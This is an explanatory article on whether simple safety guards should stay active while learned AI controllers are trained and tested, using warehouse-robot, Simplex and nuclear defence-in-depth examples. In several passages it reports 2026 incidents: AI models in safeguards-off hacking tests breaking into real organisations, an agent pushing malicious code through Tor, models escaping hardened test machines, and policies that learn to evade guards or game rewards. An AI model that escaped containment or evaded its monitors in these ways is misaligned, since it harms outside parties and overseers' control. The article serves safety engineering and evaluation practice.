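# Keeping simple safety guards active alongside learned AI controllers

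## Simple guards, learned controllers and how they interfere

A learned controller is a program that decides what a machine or piece of software does next, using a method it learned in training instead of rules written by a programmer. Nobody can list in advance everything it will do, so engineers usually add a guard, a separate mechanism that can block, replace or halt the controller's actions. A guard can be as simple as a switch that cuts the motor when a robot comes too close to a person.

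Guards protect people from the controller's mistakes, but a controller that trains behind a guard never encounters the consequences of its worst actions. A controller tested with the guard on may also pass only because the guard caught its errors. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a simple guard that protects people should stay on if it spoils the training or the test.

AI companies face the same question as robotics laboratories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran hacking tests on its models without the safeguards used in its public products, to measure what the underlying models could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models in these tests broke into the real computer systems of three organisations, and that the missing safeguards would have blocked this. Neither Anthropic nor its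 testing partner knew at the time that the test machines could reach the internet.

### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a robot carries bins between shelves and packing tables while people walk the same aisles. Warehouses already use such robots, and Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, call the safety of the workers around them a critical challenge. Suppose a neural network steers this robot, and a laser scanner on the bumper has its own wire to the brakes. Whenever the scanner detects a person within two metres, it applies the brakes, whatever the network has commanded, and it releases them once the person has moved away. The scanner has no information about bins or routes.

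Real installations work in much the same way. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a method called "speed and separation monitoring" in its technical manual. The robot stops while a worker is inside a protected zone and may resume when everyone has left. Some versions add an outer zone in which the robot only slows down.

### How a policy learns

A controller's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on an observation. For the warehouse robot, the observation might consist of camera images, the robot's speed and the position of the next shelf, and the action might be a wheel speed and a steering angle, updated ten times a second. The policy here is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with at least thousands of adjustable numbers. It is a *learned* policy because training set those numbers.

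Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the training loop. The policy receives an observation and chooses an action, which changes the state of the world or of a simulator. A reward function that the engineers wrote then scores the new state, for example with one point for a delivered bin and a small fraction of a point for each metre of progress. The training algorithm stores the observation, action and reward as one sample. From time to time, it uses the samples to adjust the numbers in the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The loop then repeats with the slightly changed policy.

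The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less. A common form of the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ is slightly below 1. A bin that arrives late then adds less to the sum than one that arrives early. Anything that delays the robot, including a guard, can therefore change what the policy learns.

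Early in training the policy acts more or less at random, and the algorithm can learn the consequences of driving too fast only if the robot does so at least once. This is why most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, although Hamilton and colleagues point out that a policy that did well in simulation can perform poorly on real hardware. There is nobody to protect in a simulator, so the only reason to switch the guard on there is its effect on the policy. On a real warehouse floor, protecting people is another reason to use it.

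Language models can go through the same loop. The action may be a command the model runs on a computer, and the reward may depend on whether the finished program works.

### Filters, tripwires and circuit breakers

A filter checks each action or output and blocks or replaces the unacceptable ones. The speed limiter in a delivery van is a filter that keeps the van to its maximum speed even when the driver presses the pedal to the floor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. Its "auto mode" uses a second model as a filter, which checks potentially damaging commands before they run and can block them. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that auto mode is now the default setting.

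Refusing an unsafe action is often not enough in robotics, since a moving robot has to do something. A filter may replace the proposed action with another, such as braking, or change it to the nearest safe action, for example by reducing a commanded speed from three metres per second to one. It can also remove unsafe actions from the policy's options before the policy chooses. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared these methods and found that replacement performed best on its benchmarks. The Simplex architecture is a replacement filter in which a simple backup controller takes over from the main one when safety is at risk.

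A tripwire, such as a smoke alarm, alerts people or stops the system when it detects one telltale event. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had one go off during a hacking test on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff investigated and found that an AI agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real, public software project. They ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert.

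A circuit breaker halts the whole system when a limit is crossed and keeps it halted until someone resets it. The name comes from the electrical device that cuts the current when a circuit draws too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that works on top of Claude Code's filter. The model stops and a human has to step in after the filter refuses three times in a row, or twenty times in one session.

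"Circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated technique for language models. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes retraining a model so that internal activity that would have led to harmful text leads to a refusal or incoherent output instead. The name has caught on, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that work on a model's internals, has a separate entry for the technique. This kind of circuit breaker changes the policy itself, so there is no separate mechanism that halts the system and has to be reset.

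The warehouse robot's two-metre stop is a tripwire, because the brakes release by themselves. If a supervisor had to press a restart button each time, the stop would be a circuit breaker. A device that only capped the robot's speed near people would be a filter. A trigger is any occasion when a guard's condition is met, whether or not the guard then acts, because engineers can also set a guard to only record its triggers.

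### Crude guards and learned guards

A crude guard follows a few fixed rules. Examples include the two-metre stop, a speed limit, and a list of network addresses that a computer may not contact. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an even blunter network rule, under which the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. An engineer can read a rule like this and work out when it will trigger.

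Other guards are themselves trained models. A misuse classifier, for example, judges whether a request or an action belongs to a forbidden category, such as writing malware. It can handle cases that no fixed list would cover, but nobody can tell how reliable it is by reading it, so its makers have to measure its error rates. In Anthropic's measurements, the auto mode filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and let through 17% of the actions in which the assistant really had overstepped its instructions, though the second figure is based on only 52 cases. The two kinds of guard often work together. In Claude Code, a fixed list allows harmless operations such as reading a file, and the learned filter checks only the rest.

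Much of the evidence from 2026 is about learned guards. The guards that Anthropic and AISI deliberately switched off for their hacking tests were mainly misuse classifiers, so the lessons may not apply to a bumper scanner. The incidents are relevant to crude guards in one respect, because a block on internet access would have been a crude guard and neither set of tests had a working one. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, while in Anthropic's tests it was open by mistake.

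### What a guard disturbs, and when

A guard can be on or off during training, evaluation (when people test and judge the policy) and deployment (when the system does real work). "Switching the guard off" can refer to any of these stages, and the dispute is mostly about training and evaluation.

OSHA's manual cites studies from Sweden and Japan which indicate that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, programming, testing and maintenance. People then work within the robot's reach, and some of the usual safeguards may be inactive. The manual recommends using other guards in their place. For example, while a worker teaches a robot its movements at close range, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position.

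Interference is any change that a guard makes to what a policy learns or to what a test of the policy measures. For example, during training the warehouse robot heads for a worker at full speed. The guard stops the robot, the worker steps aside, and the bin arrives a few seconds late. The stored sample then pairs the full-speed action with a tolerable outcome, so only the small penalty for the delay leads the algorithm to choose that action less often.

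A policy that has learned in this way may show dependence, meaning that it becomes less safe or performs worse without the guard it trained with. Hamilton and colleagues tested each finished policy for dependence by running it with the guard on and with it off. In one simulated task, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, policies that had trained with a guard but no penalty for triggering it succeeded in 92% of attempts with the guard on and 34% with it off.

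The obvious remedy is to subtract some reward whenever the guard steps in. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found it hard to choose the right penalty. In one simulated task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the guard acted, while at 0.1 the policy learned to put avoiding the guard above everything else, and penalties that strong tended to ruin its performance on the task. With language models, another worry is that a penalized model will learn to evade the guard instead of behaving better. When Anthropic added a classifier to some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging evasion.

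A guard that changes how a controller learns can also improve that learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a controller for a drifting car with and without a filter. Training with the filter converged faster and reached higher average rewards, and the filter corrected the controller less as training went on.

Masking occurs when a guard hides a policy's failures from the people testing it. Imagine two versions of the warehouse robot. One steers around people from five metres away, and the other drives straight at them until the brakes come on. With the stop active, both may finish a week of tests without a collision, so a tester who counts only collisions will rate them as equally safe. Counting how often the stop triggers would reveal the difference. With language models, guards often hide a skill instead. Testers can't measure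 how well a model hacks if its hacking commands never run, and both AISI and Anthropic gave this reason for testing without classifiers.

A guard can also make a false intervention, acting when the policy's action would have been safe. For example, a robot may stop for a worker who is behind a steel fence, a metre and a half from the aisle. Thumm and colleagues mention sudden braking, which can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the machinery, and the time a robot needs to recover from a full stop. In Claude Code the harm is smaller, since a wrongly blocked command usually means one retry. False interventions also distort training and testing. If the guard stops the robot at the same fence every day, the policy may learn to avoid a safe aisle, and a test on that site will understate how well the robot drives.

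### Three answers

How much this matters depends on whether the finished product is the policy alone or the policy with its guard. Hamilton and colleagues rank training methods by how well the policy performs *without* its guard. By that measure, the most consistent method was training without a guard and penalising violations of the safety limits. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, instead treat the filter as part of the policy's environment. They prove that an ideal filter does not reduce eventual performance as long as the same filter stays on in deployment. Recent robotics work takes up this idea. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy through the filter so that it adapts to the filter's interventions, and in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) the policy learns ways of doing its task that avoid needless corrections.

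There are three main positions on how to use a guard with a learned controller. One is that the guard should always stay on, because the controller can do harm in training and testing as well as in use, and preventing that harm justifies some interference. Another is that engineers should switch the guard off for training and testing, in a simulator or some other sealed setting, so that the controller learns to be safe without it and testers see how the controller behaves by itself. The third is that engineers should train, test and deploy the controller and guard as one system, and that how the controller would behave alone matters little if it will never run alone.

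## The case for keeping guards active at all times

The argument for never switching a guard off draws on decades of work on aircraft, nuclear reactors and industrial machinery. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned policy can fail in ways that nobody is able to list in advance.
2. A simple guard follows so few rules that engineers can check it completely.
3. A policy is least trustworthy while it is still training and during its first tests.
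4. Therefore training and early testing are the worst times to remove the guard.

### What engineers can check

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat every neural network controller as untrustworthy by definition. Networks make errors on objects absent from their training data, and an attacker can produce a confident wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. The researchers also found a less familiar failure when they tested a small rover in laboratory corridors, driven by a neural network that commanded at most one metre per second. When they doubled the network's output to imitate a cyberattack, the rover still finished the course, but it weaved from side to side and came close to the walls, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training. The weaving was harder to see at normal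 speed, so ordinary tests could easily have missed it.

One response is to prove mathematically that the learned controller is safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, call this typically intractable for sophisticated controllers. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe severe difficulties with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that some newer robots and vehicles use. Proof methods scale badly to models of that size, and it is hard to specify exactly what such a model should do. Zheng and colleagues recommend proving properties of the simpler parts around the model, including a backup controller that can take over from it.

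Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the advantage of simple parts in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide presentation of the paper, gives Sha's formula for the probability R that a program runs for a time t without failing:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the development effort, and k is a constant. If kt = 1 and E = 10, a program of complexity 1 has a 90% chance of running without failure. A program a tenth as complex has a 99% chance with the same effort. The numbers are only illustrative. Sha chose the formula because it fits a few plausible assumptions, such as that more complex programs have more bugs.

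A guard can be simple because its task is simple. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, distinguish the complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. Finding a route through a busy warehouse is a complex problem however well someone programs it. Stopping when a scanner detects a person within two metres is a much simpler one. An engineer can test the guard by placing a dummy at many angles around the robot, varying the robot's speed and load, and checking whether the robot stops.

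The claim that simple guards can be "checked completely" is still too strong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that almost all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than from code that failed to meet them. In *The Therac-25* (2017), she points out that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. Engineers can confirm that a robot always brakes at two metres without finding out whether two metres is enough. The claim also doesn't cover learned guards, such as misuse classifiers.

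### How the Simplex architecture works

Sha's Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller that they cannot verify. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs for sorting a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first, but it may only rearrange the items and it has a time limit. A short checking program then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if time has run out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, and it arrives quickly whenever the fast program works.

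Control systems rarely allow such a check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command. This requires a high-performance controller, which does the normal work and may be a neural network, and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. They also have to work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the machine within its safety limits. The system then repeats the following cycle many times a second:

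1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
3. A decision rule predicts the state that would result.
4. If that state is inside the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. The backup brings the machine well inside the region, and the high-performance controller resumes.

Nesti and colleagues built a version for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motorised arm has to balance upright. Its state x consists of four numbers, the angles of the pole and the arm and the speeds at which they are changing. They estimated the recoverable region as all states for which xᵀPx < 1, where P is a table of weights calculated from a model of the pendulum. The value of xᵀPx works as a danger score, which is zero when the pole is upright and still and rises as the pole tips or speeds up.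 The backup took over when the score reached 1 and handed control back only when it had dropped below 0.1, since a single threshold could have made the controllers alternate rapidly. In one test, the neural network started to lose control of the pole after a hard push, and the backup recovered it.

They left out the prediction in step 3 and checked only the current state, because the computer had little time for each cycle and their estimate of the region was cautious. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments, but they warn other designers that a single bad command could in principle put a machine beyond recovery.

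Sha's example from industry is the Boeing 777 airliner. Its normal flight software is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. Sha writes that the 777 should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable. He also writes that engineers of any such system must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part will act in time and work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

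### Why the robot has to brake early

The decision rule must act before the machine reaches a forbidden state. Foo's slides compare waiting until then to trying to prevent a crash by braking just before the car hits the wall.

Suppose that the warehouse robot travels at v = 3 metres per second, takes t = 0.1 seconds to react, and then slows by a = 3 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

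vt + v²/(2a) = 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 metres.

If the scanner triggers at two metres, the robot stops 20 centimetres from a person who is standing still. If it triggers at one metre, the robot hits the person at about 2.2 metres per second while still braking. The backup controller, here just the brakes, works perfectly in both cases. The recoverable region is the set of states where the distance to the person is greater than the stopping distance, and with a one-metre trigger the robot can leave that region before the scanner triggers.

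The same calculation shows that a guard can work as specified and still stop the robot too late or too early. At 4 metres per second the robot needs about 3.1 metres to stop, so the two-metre rule fails. The rule also fails at 3 metres per second if the worker is walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, because the worker covers about 1.65 metres while the robot is stopping. At 1 metre per second the robot needs only 27 centimetres, so the rule stops it much earlier than necessary.

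The guard on Nesti and colleagues' rover had several distance zones. The outer zone capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second and the next at 1 metre per second. The innermost triggered a full stop, after which a human operator had to give permission before the network could drive again. The speed caps are filters and the stop is a circuit breaker. The researchers set the caps by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. They then drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second to check that it stopped in time. In another run, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the guard triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.

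In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for ignoring the real-time deadline by which a dangerous course must be corrected.

### New controllers are the riskiest

Removing the guard during training leaves the machine under the control of its least predictable component. The policy starts out nearly random and changes with every update, so a good test result from yesterday may not hold today. Early tests are also the first chance to discover failures nobody anticipated.

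Nesti and colleagues trace Sha's Simplex design to the need to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines, and to update control software while a system is running. Sha's group also built Telelab, a demonstration that let people send their own control software over the web to a real inverted pendulum. Users could plant bugs on purpose, and Telelab would detect that control was getting worse and take over before the pendulum fell.

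Guards should stay active even during tests in a sealed setting, where they may seem unnecessary because no outsiders are at risk. The people running a test can be wrong about whether it is sealed, as Anthropic and its testing partner were in 2026, and an active guard still protects outsiders when that happens.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels for a nuclear plant. Cautious design and good construction should prevent abnormal events. Control and monitoring systems catch those that still occur, and dedicated safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for. If those fail, staff try to limit the damage to the plant, and emergency services outside the plant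 protect the public from any radioactive release.

The report also states that having several layers "does not justify continued operation in the absence of one element". All layers are normally available while a plant is producing power, and "an appropriate number" is enough at other times. By the same standard, a robot moving among warehouse workers should keep its bumper scanner even if it has a good policy and a supervisor with a stop button. A robot that exists only in a simulator would need less protection, so the nuclear rule doesn't support keeping every guard on everywhere.

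Several layers are of little use if one event disables them all. The 1996 report gives the examples of fire and flooding, which can start an accident and also knock out the equipment for dealing with it. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), which applies the principle to small modular reactors, calls for adequate independence between the levels. It warns that reactors that share a control room or a cooling pool may be more likely to fail together.

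A second copy of a learned controller would make a poor guard. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes ordinary redundancy as vulnerable to faults that the copies share, which are common in learned components. A Simplex backup uses a different, simpler method, so it is less likely to fail in the same situation as the learned controller.

OpenAI stated a similar principle in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It wrote that each security objective needs multiple, overlapping and independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". However, OpenAI did not conclude that every control must always be on, and it defended running hacking tests without the classifiers used in its products because these tests measure what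 a model can do.

### Separate safety systems and hardware backups

Engineers can make a guard more independent by physically separating it from the controller. IEC 61511, an international standard for process plants such as refineries, distinguishes the ordinary control system from the safety system, which shuts down a process that crosses a limit. It calls for enough separation that a fault in ordinary control cannot compromise the safety system. A stuck pressure controller should therefore not affect the sensor and valve that relieve dangerous pressure.

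The IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2018) is a standard for separating control and electrical systems. It applies even to temporary installations, such as extra equipment for commissioning tests and experiments, when they form part of systems important to safety, so running a test doesn't justify connecting systems that should be separate.

Nesti and colleagues separated the guard from the rover's neural network on one computer using a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network ran in one virtual machine, with internet access but no direct control of the motors. The guard ran in another without internet access, and every motor command had to pass through it. This protects the guard from an attacker who takes over the neural network's virtual machine, but the guard still depends on software and on the chip they share.

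Leveson criticizes how often software has replaced hardware backups and interlocks (devices that physically prevent a dangerous action) in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. She writes that software also often controls the hardware backups that remain. One of her main cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. Engineers would not knowingly build a machine in which one broken part could cause a catastrophe, and Leveson wants them to apply the same standard to software errors. Unlike wear in a switch, software faults are usually present in the design from the start, so a long period without trouble may only mean that the dangerous situation hasn't come up yet.

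Leveson also distrusts calculated probabilities of software failure, which would include numbers from a formula like Sha's. She prefers the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing. Under this rule, a measured stopping distance would count as evidence, but an estimate of how rarely a neural network will drive at someone would not. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average, and by 2017 it had lost no SUBSAFE submarine. Many things changed under the programme, so it is unclear from this record how much the evidence rule contributed.

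She writes that there can be good reasons to silence an alarm, but a new operator must be able to see that someone has done so. She was surprised by how many newer safety-critical systems had unsafe features, including alarms that operators could turn off without leaving any sign.

### What active guards cost

Sha expected a good backup to restrict the main controller very little. According to Foo's slides, the backup can generally keep the machine stable over a wider range of states than the high-performance controller. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that guards still step in too often because a decision rule can rely only on states that engineers have *proved* recoverable. The approximations in these proofs add up, so the proven region is smaller than the real one, and the backup sometimes takes over when there is no danger. Their system tries to reduce these false interventions while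 the machine is running. Whenever the guard acts, the system tries to prove that the state the controller was heading for is also recoverable. If it succeeds, the guard allows that state next time.

Filters can also chatter, switching on and off rapidly near a limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives this as one reason to choose Simplex for machines with little computing power. But some versions of Simplex save time by using formulas worked out in advance, and these formulas are only as reliable as the underlying mathematical description of the safe states.

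A backup can be wrong as well as overcautious. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex assume a verified backup and a correct decision rule, and they write that the safety guarantees are lost without the verification. Chemical plants often lack a precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the recoverable region by experiment. Even for the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues could only test samples from the edge of their estimated region. They found no state from which the backup failed, but they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

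Engineers may also weaken a guard to keep the machine useful. The rover's corridor was only about two metres wide, so large safety zones at the sides would have caused many false stops. Nesti and colleagues made these zones smaller, reasoning that the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. The guard's protection at the sides therefore relied on a limit in the controller, which the simulated attack removed. The rover did not crash in that run, but a guard that relies on the controller is less independent than the argument for Simplex assumes.

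Nesti and colleagues say one benefit of their design is that a neural network could be trained directly on a physical machine, but they did not try this. They trained the rover's network in a simulator, where a crash ended the run with a 100-point penalty, and then used it to drive the real rover without further training.

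## The case for switching guards off in training and testing

Engineers who switch guards off for training or tests expect to switch them on again before the system does real work, such as running a warehouse robot among people. They argue that a guard spoils measurements, keeps the policy from learning things it needs to learn, and protects nobody in a sealed setting.

### What a guarded test measures

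A test with the guard on measures the policy and the guard together. Suppose a language model can break into a practice computer in 60% of attempts, and a misuse classifier stops 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The test then records a success rate of 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. A far weaker model that can succeed in only 4% of attempts also scores 3% if its classifier stops a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded.

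In general, a test with the guard on gives p(1 − b), where p is the model's own success rate and b is the fraction of successes that the guard blocks. Testers can't work out p from this number without knowing b. A test with the guard off gives p, and comparing the two results gives b. Counting blocked commands is a poor substitute because a break-in takes many steps, and if the classifier stops the first one, testers can only guess whether the rest would have worked.

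AI companies need to know what a model can do without safeguards so that they can decide which safeguards it requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes the procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Companies name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then test whether a new model has any of them. For Meta, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), one such capability is breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. If a company tested for this with the safeguards on, the model might fail only because the safeguards worked, and the company might conclude that it didn't need them.

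OpenAI (2026) lowers safeguards in some outside tests of its models because, it says, those tests are meant "to measure underlying capability". AISI can switch off the developers' classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner, and it describes doing so as common practice. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. The practice was not universal in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed some developers that had tested a model without safety mitigations and others that had reported no tests.

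The measurement argument applies only to guards that change the score, as a misuse classifier does in a hacking test. A rule that blocks connections outside the practice network does not change the score unless the task requires the internet, and a monitor that only records what happens does not change it either. Yet Anthropic writes that the models in its 2026 incidents ran without its classifiers or its usual misuse monitoring.

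### Capability elicitation

Switching off a guard is one part of capability elicitation, the attempt to find out the most a trained model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts. They can provide tools, such as a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and keep the best. They can also run the model inside a program that makes it revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI says research indicates that such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would.

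Allowing repeated attempts can alone raise a measured success rate substantially. The Future of Life Institute notes that one developer reported hacking results as "pass@12", which counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each would pass 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²).

A model may still refuse a task after testers have switched off the classifier, because it learned to refuse during safety training. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions for testing. These have fewer safety restrictions and sometimes extra training in the dangerous skill. Anthropic calls its versions "helpful-only". Such versions are different policies from the ordinary model, so their results don't show how the ordinary model would behave without its guard. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents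 still had their safety training.

### Why testers want an upper bound

Evaluators want an upper bound, a level of performance that the model will not exceed in anyone's hands, because they worry that the guard will be missing when someone later tries to do harm. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article published by the research group FAR.AI, gives three ways this could happen. An attacker might find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards), use further training to remove the model's restrictions, or steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Stolen weights would not include the classifiers, which are separate programs.

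A company may also configure the guard differently for different customers, as developers already do for AISI. People discover better prompts and tools after a model's release, sometimes within months, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a margin to the test results or treating them as valid for a limited time.

However, a test cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves the model can do at least that much, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompt. Removing the guard brings the measured score closer to the model's limit without showing where that limit is. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing with safeguards off but acknowledges that such tests only approximate the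 worst case.

Scores can also overstate how well a model would do in a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may have seen published solutions to some hacking challenges in training, and that practice networks often have no defenders.

The upper-bound argument also assumes that someone could realistically remove the guard. This is a fair assumption for today's language models, and the Forum writes that even attackers with few resources can use jailbreaks or simple retraining. It says the case for testing low-refusal models may weaken if safeguards become much harder to get around. The argument is already weaker for a bumper scanner with its own wire to the brakes, because a prompt can't stop it from braking. An owner could still unplug the scanner or install the same neural network in a robot without one.

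### What a policy learns from its mistakes

When a guard is on during training, driving at a worker only delays the robot's delivery, so training does little to discourage it. Suppose the warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second and earns 1 point for delivering a bin, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per decision. A worker is standing in the aisle. The robot can take a detour that adds four seconds, or it can drive straight at the worker, in which case the guard stops it and the worker moves away after three seconds. The detour multiplies the value of the bin by 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.961 and the stop multiplies it by 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.970, so the policy earns slightly more by driving at the worker.

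In a simulator with the guard off, driving at people sometimes ends in a collision. Suppose a collision loses the policy 100 points, as a crash does in Nesti and colleagues' simulator. If only one such approach in a thousand ends in a collision, the average penalty is 0.1 points per approach. The detour loses at most 0.04 points, so the policy now scores higher by going around.

Here the robot learns as much from the penalty as from the missing guard. Engineers could instead leave the guard on and subtract points each time it stops the robot, although Thumm and colleagues found it hard to choose the right penalty. If the reward function doesn't penalize the harm, switching off the guard can reinforce harmful behavior. Suppose a coding model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests, and one program passes by deleting another team's files. A filter would block the deletion, but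 without one the program earns full reward, so training makes the deletion more likely.

The simulator also has to model the consequences accurately. If simulated workers always stand still, the policy never learns what happens when one steps backwards. Even learning those consequences perfectly matters less if the robot will always have its scanner. However, the docking policies that Hamilton and colleagues trained with a guard did much worse without it.

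For language models, the public case for switching guards off is mostly about measurement. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI defend their safeguards-off tests without claiming that the model needs to learn from its mistakes.

### Is the test environment really sealed?

If a simulator or test environment is isolated well enough to prevent all real harm, it can substitute for the guard, and switching the guard off adds no risk. This is a good argument for a robot in a physics simulator. The policy there outputs only wheel speeds and steering angles, which the simulator uses to update a simulated position, so no output can move a real robot.

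The argument is much weaker for a language model that attacks practice machines. The model runs real commands on a real computer, and only network settings and software barriers, which people have to configure correctly, separate it from everyone else's computers. These barriers are also guards, so switching off the classifier leaves the testers with fewer layers of protection.

Anthropic writes that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Its own tests in 2026 did not meet this condition. The earliest incidents date from April, and the company found them in July. One wrong setting can affect every test on the same machines until someone notices it, so thousands of uneventful runs are weak evidence that an environment is contained.

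The barriers must also withstand a deliberate search for weaknesses, because that is what a hacking test asks the model to do. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environments in which it trains and tests new ones. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training. OpenAI also notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they may be less predictable than released products. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development.

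The argument from measurement can conflict with the argument from sealing. Testers have a reason to allow internet access if they want the highest score, since it is one of AISI's elicitation techniques, and a reason to block it if they rely on the environment to prevent harm. AISI chose to allow it in July 2026 so that its agents could download tools and work under the conditions of a capable human attacker. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the danger.

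### What published guidance recommends

Industry guidance supports testing without safeguards as one test among several. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 report describes hacking tests at three stages. Developers often test a model before adding any safety measures, to find its maximum capability, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards help. They also test as close to release as possible, because late changes may have altered what the model can do. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices recommends testing both the underlying model and the full system. It calls the full-system test the most faithful test of a product's safety, since customers rarely get the model without its safeguards.

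*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that companies should publish safety results for their models both with and without safeguards. Readers can't tell whether the safeguards work if they see only a reassuring result from the model without them, because the model may lack the skill to do harm. If they see only a reassuring result with safeguards, they can't tell what would happen after a jailbreak.

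According to the Forum's 2026 report, one common kind of hacking test takes place in an isolated, strictly controlled environment. In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, gave more detail on how to achieve that isolation in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices for training and evaluating highly capable agents. They tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Where possible, an agent should be able to reach only network addresses on an approved list, and any necessary traffic should go through a monitored gateway. Developers should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and should have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them.

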